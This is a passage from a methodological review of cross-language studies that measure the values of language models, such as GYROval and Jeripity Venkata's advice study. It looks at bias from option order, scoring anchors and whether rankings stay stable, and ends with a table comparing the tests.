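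Scores changed much more than the rankings suggest. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else. The share also varied by theme, from 55% for science to 76% for family. Didenko and colleagues emphasise these two shifts, each more than 20% of the scale, and neither comes from language. Using Russian changed a model's score by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and no change was significant across scenarios after correction for multiple tests.

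A small average shift does not show that the individual scenarios are equivalent. With 112 scenarios on an axis, a change of 3 points is a net change of about three choices. Three choices may have changed, or 20 may have changed in one direction and 17 in the other.

In an earlier study with questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and colleagues found that language often made more difference than the choice of model. They attribute the new result mainly to its detailed scenarios. They may be right, but they also changed the theory, the questions and most of the models, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

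### What can bias a choice between two options

Vignettes correct for differences in how respondents use a graded scale, but a choice between two described actions has no such scale. For example, a model might be asked whether a daughter should accept a job offer in another city or stay near her parents. The model picks one of these actions instead of a category like "strongly agree." The researcher could also ask which option an invented person such as Ana would choose. The answer would show whether the model interpreted Ana's views correctly, which helps check a translation, but it would not provide a threshold for correcting the model's own choice.

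The choice can still suffer from differential item functioning. Let θ be the model's leaning towards independence and b the leaning at which accepting the job and staying are equally likely. If the model also has a preference c for whichever option comes second, the probability that it accepts the job is

- 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ − c)) if accepting comes second
- 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ + c)) if accepting comes first.

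The value of b can change with the language for two reasons. A model reading Russian may imagine parents with smaller pensions, even if the translation is perfect. The translation may also be inaccurate, for example if "ask her to stay" becomes "beg her to stay" in Russian. In either case, the model could choose differently without valuing independence any less.

Option order is easier to correct for. If θ = b and c = 0.4, the model accepts the job 60% of the time when accepting is listed second and 40% when it is listed first. Asking in both orders and averaging gives the correct 50%.

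GYROval always shows the options in the same order. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them (91.5%). A model with no leaning that picked the second option 60% of the time would therefore score about 58% instead of 50%, an error larger than the average effect of Russian. Second options are also longer and contain more hedging words. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but Didenko and colleagues no longer have its sample size, models or results. They plan to repeat part of the test in both orders.

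Reverse-keyed items can't settle the matter, because neither option negates the other. Human data can't settle it either, because no people have answered the scenarios. A score of 70% therefore doesn't show whether a model is more or less emancipative than Russians or Americans, so Didenko and colleagues chose not to place the models on the cultural map of countries.

### Common anchor scenarios

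Researchers could replace vignettes with anchor scenarios that have the same difficulty b in every language. If a model chose differently on the anchors in different languages, that would be evidence of a different leaning. If it chose the same way on the anchors but differently on another scenario, translation probably changed that scenario. As in educational testing, a shift that affected every anchor would go undetected.

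Anchors would be easier to defend if they differed in something countable. In different versions of the job scenario, the parents could need their daughter's help never, once a week, three times a week or every day. The researcher would record where the model switches from accepting the job to staying. A switch at three times a week in English and at once a week in Russian would be easier to interpret than a difference of 3 points in a score, though bilingual readers would still have to check that the family's situation is the same in both languages.

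*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) shows how part of this could work for political statements. The researchers applied item response theory to 105 statements about American politics and trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B to calibrate the scale. Their method separately estimates how readily a model avoids a question and which way it leans when it answers. They conclude that the original models mostly avoided taking sides.

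They also say the approach has the advantage of detecting differential item functioning, but they worked only in English. Their 630 answers per statement came from six versions of two models, which are far too few independent respondents to test for it.

The trained versions of a model could serve as another kind of anchor, though nobody appears to have tried this. A researcher would give the same test in each language to the left-trained, right-trained and original versions, and report where the original falls between the other two. This would resemble the simple formula with two vignettes. It would work only if the training had equal effects in every language, which the results of Weeber and colleagues make plausible for five European languages.

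### Advice in the model's own words

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for free-form advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. The prompts named one of ten countries as the user's own and varied the language separately. Two other language models scored each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

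When the country was named in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's own language than in English. Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. The opposite shifts are probably real differences between Claude and Gemini, because if the scoring models rated some languages as more individualist, all three results should have moved in the same direction. The shifts are small, however, and the two scoring models' ratings correlated only moderately (0.58).

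The main finding, that advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is much weaker. Jeripity Venkata rescaled World Values Survey averages to a 1-to-5 scale and subtracted them from the advice scores. On women's careers in India, for instance, an advice score of 3.9 would be 1.82 points above the survey's 2.08. But nothing links the two scales, so a 3.9 for advice and a 3.9 in the survey may not mean the same degree of individualism. Anchors would be simple to add here. The scoring models could rate a few fixed pieces of advice in every language, and people in each country could rate the same texts.

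### When stable rankings are enough

A ranking is enough to choose between models that are far apart, if they will be used under conditions like those of the test. In GYROval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the top in every role and GPT-5 near the bottom. Someone who wants the more emancipative of the two can therefore choose Claude Sonnet 4.5, provided that the order of the options did not produce the gap. The ranking is not a sound basis for choosing between two models in the middle of the table.

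Rankings don't show whether one model's scores are comparable between languages. If Russian raised every model's score by 20 points, the ranking would be identical, but every comparison between Russian and English would be wrong. A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the ranking reflects values. A model that ranks high because it favors second options in every role, theme and language will keep its high rank in all of them. Huang and colleagues found that this preference depends mainly on the model, so GYROval could realistically have this problem.

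A ranking's stability also depends on how much the models differ. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, pairs of models differed by an average of 0.58 points on the economic axis in English, while switching to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 points. In GYROval, the models' scores covered a range of 29 percentage points, and switching to Russian moved them by 3 or 4. Rankings would therefore be more stable in GYROval even if both tests were equally good.

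The newest model in any of these questionnaire and scenario studies is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so the size and direction of the shifts may not carry over to current models. GPT-3.5's large move to the right in French, for example, had already disappeared in GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues put moral stories to GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5. Their study is the closest substitute for a test of late-2026 models, but it measures judgements of particular acts rather than political or cultural positions.

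| Test | Models tested | Strength | Weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Five, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | Second translation, new wordings and a second questionnaire | No anchors; five models, some nearly tied | Strong evidence that positions in different languages are not interchangeable; weak evidence for most individual shifts |
| Helwe and colleagues, and Nadeem and colleagues | Up to GPT-5 | 33 languages | Conflicting accounts of the translations; Nadeem and colleagues' scores depend on a classifier | Suggestive of language effects, but not of their cause |
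| Gurgurov and colleagues | Seven open models from 2024 and 2025 | 14 languages and 11 prompts | Same statements throughout; unequal refusals | Good evidence for differences on this questionnaire only |
| Debevc and colleagues | Eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models | Varies language, prompt and option order together | One questionnaire; no anchors | Best estimate of how much language moves a position on the Compass |
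| Weeber and colleagues | Six, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | 239 concrete policy statements; training experiment | Selected models; a test that can miss small shifts | Good evidence that models take similar sides in five European languages |
| CDEval | GPT-4 and others of its time | Introduced scenarios with two acceptable options | Prompt mixtures differ between models | Useful as a format; outdated as a comparison |
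| GYROval | 20, mostly from 2025 | Same scenarios in two languages; roles and themes fully crossed | Fixed option order; no human data | Usable for ranking models that are far apart; not for comparing scores with people |
| Jeripity Venkata | Three, up to GPT-5.4 | Separates language from country; free answers | Advice and survey scores share no scale | Moderate evidence of small language effects; weak evidence of a gap from local values |
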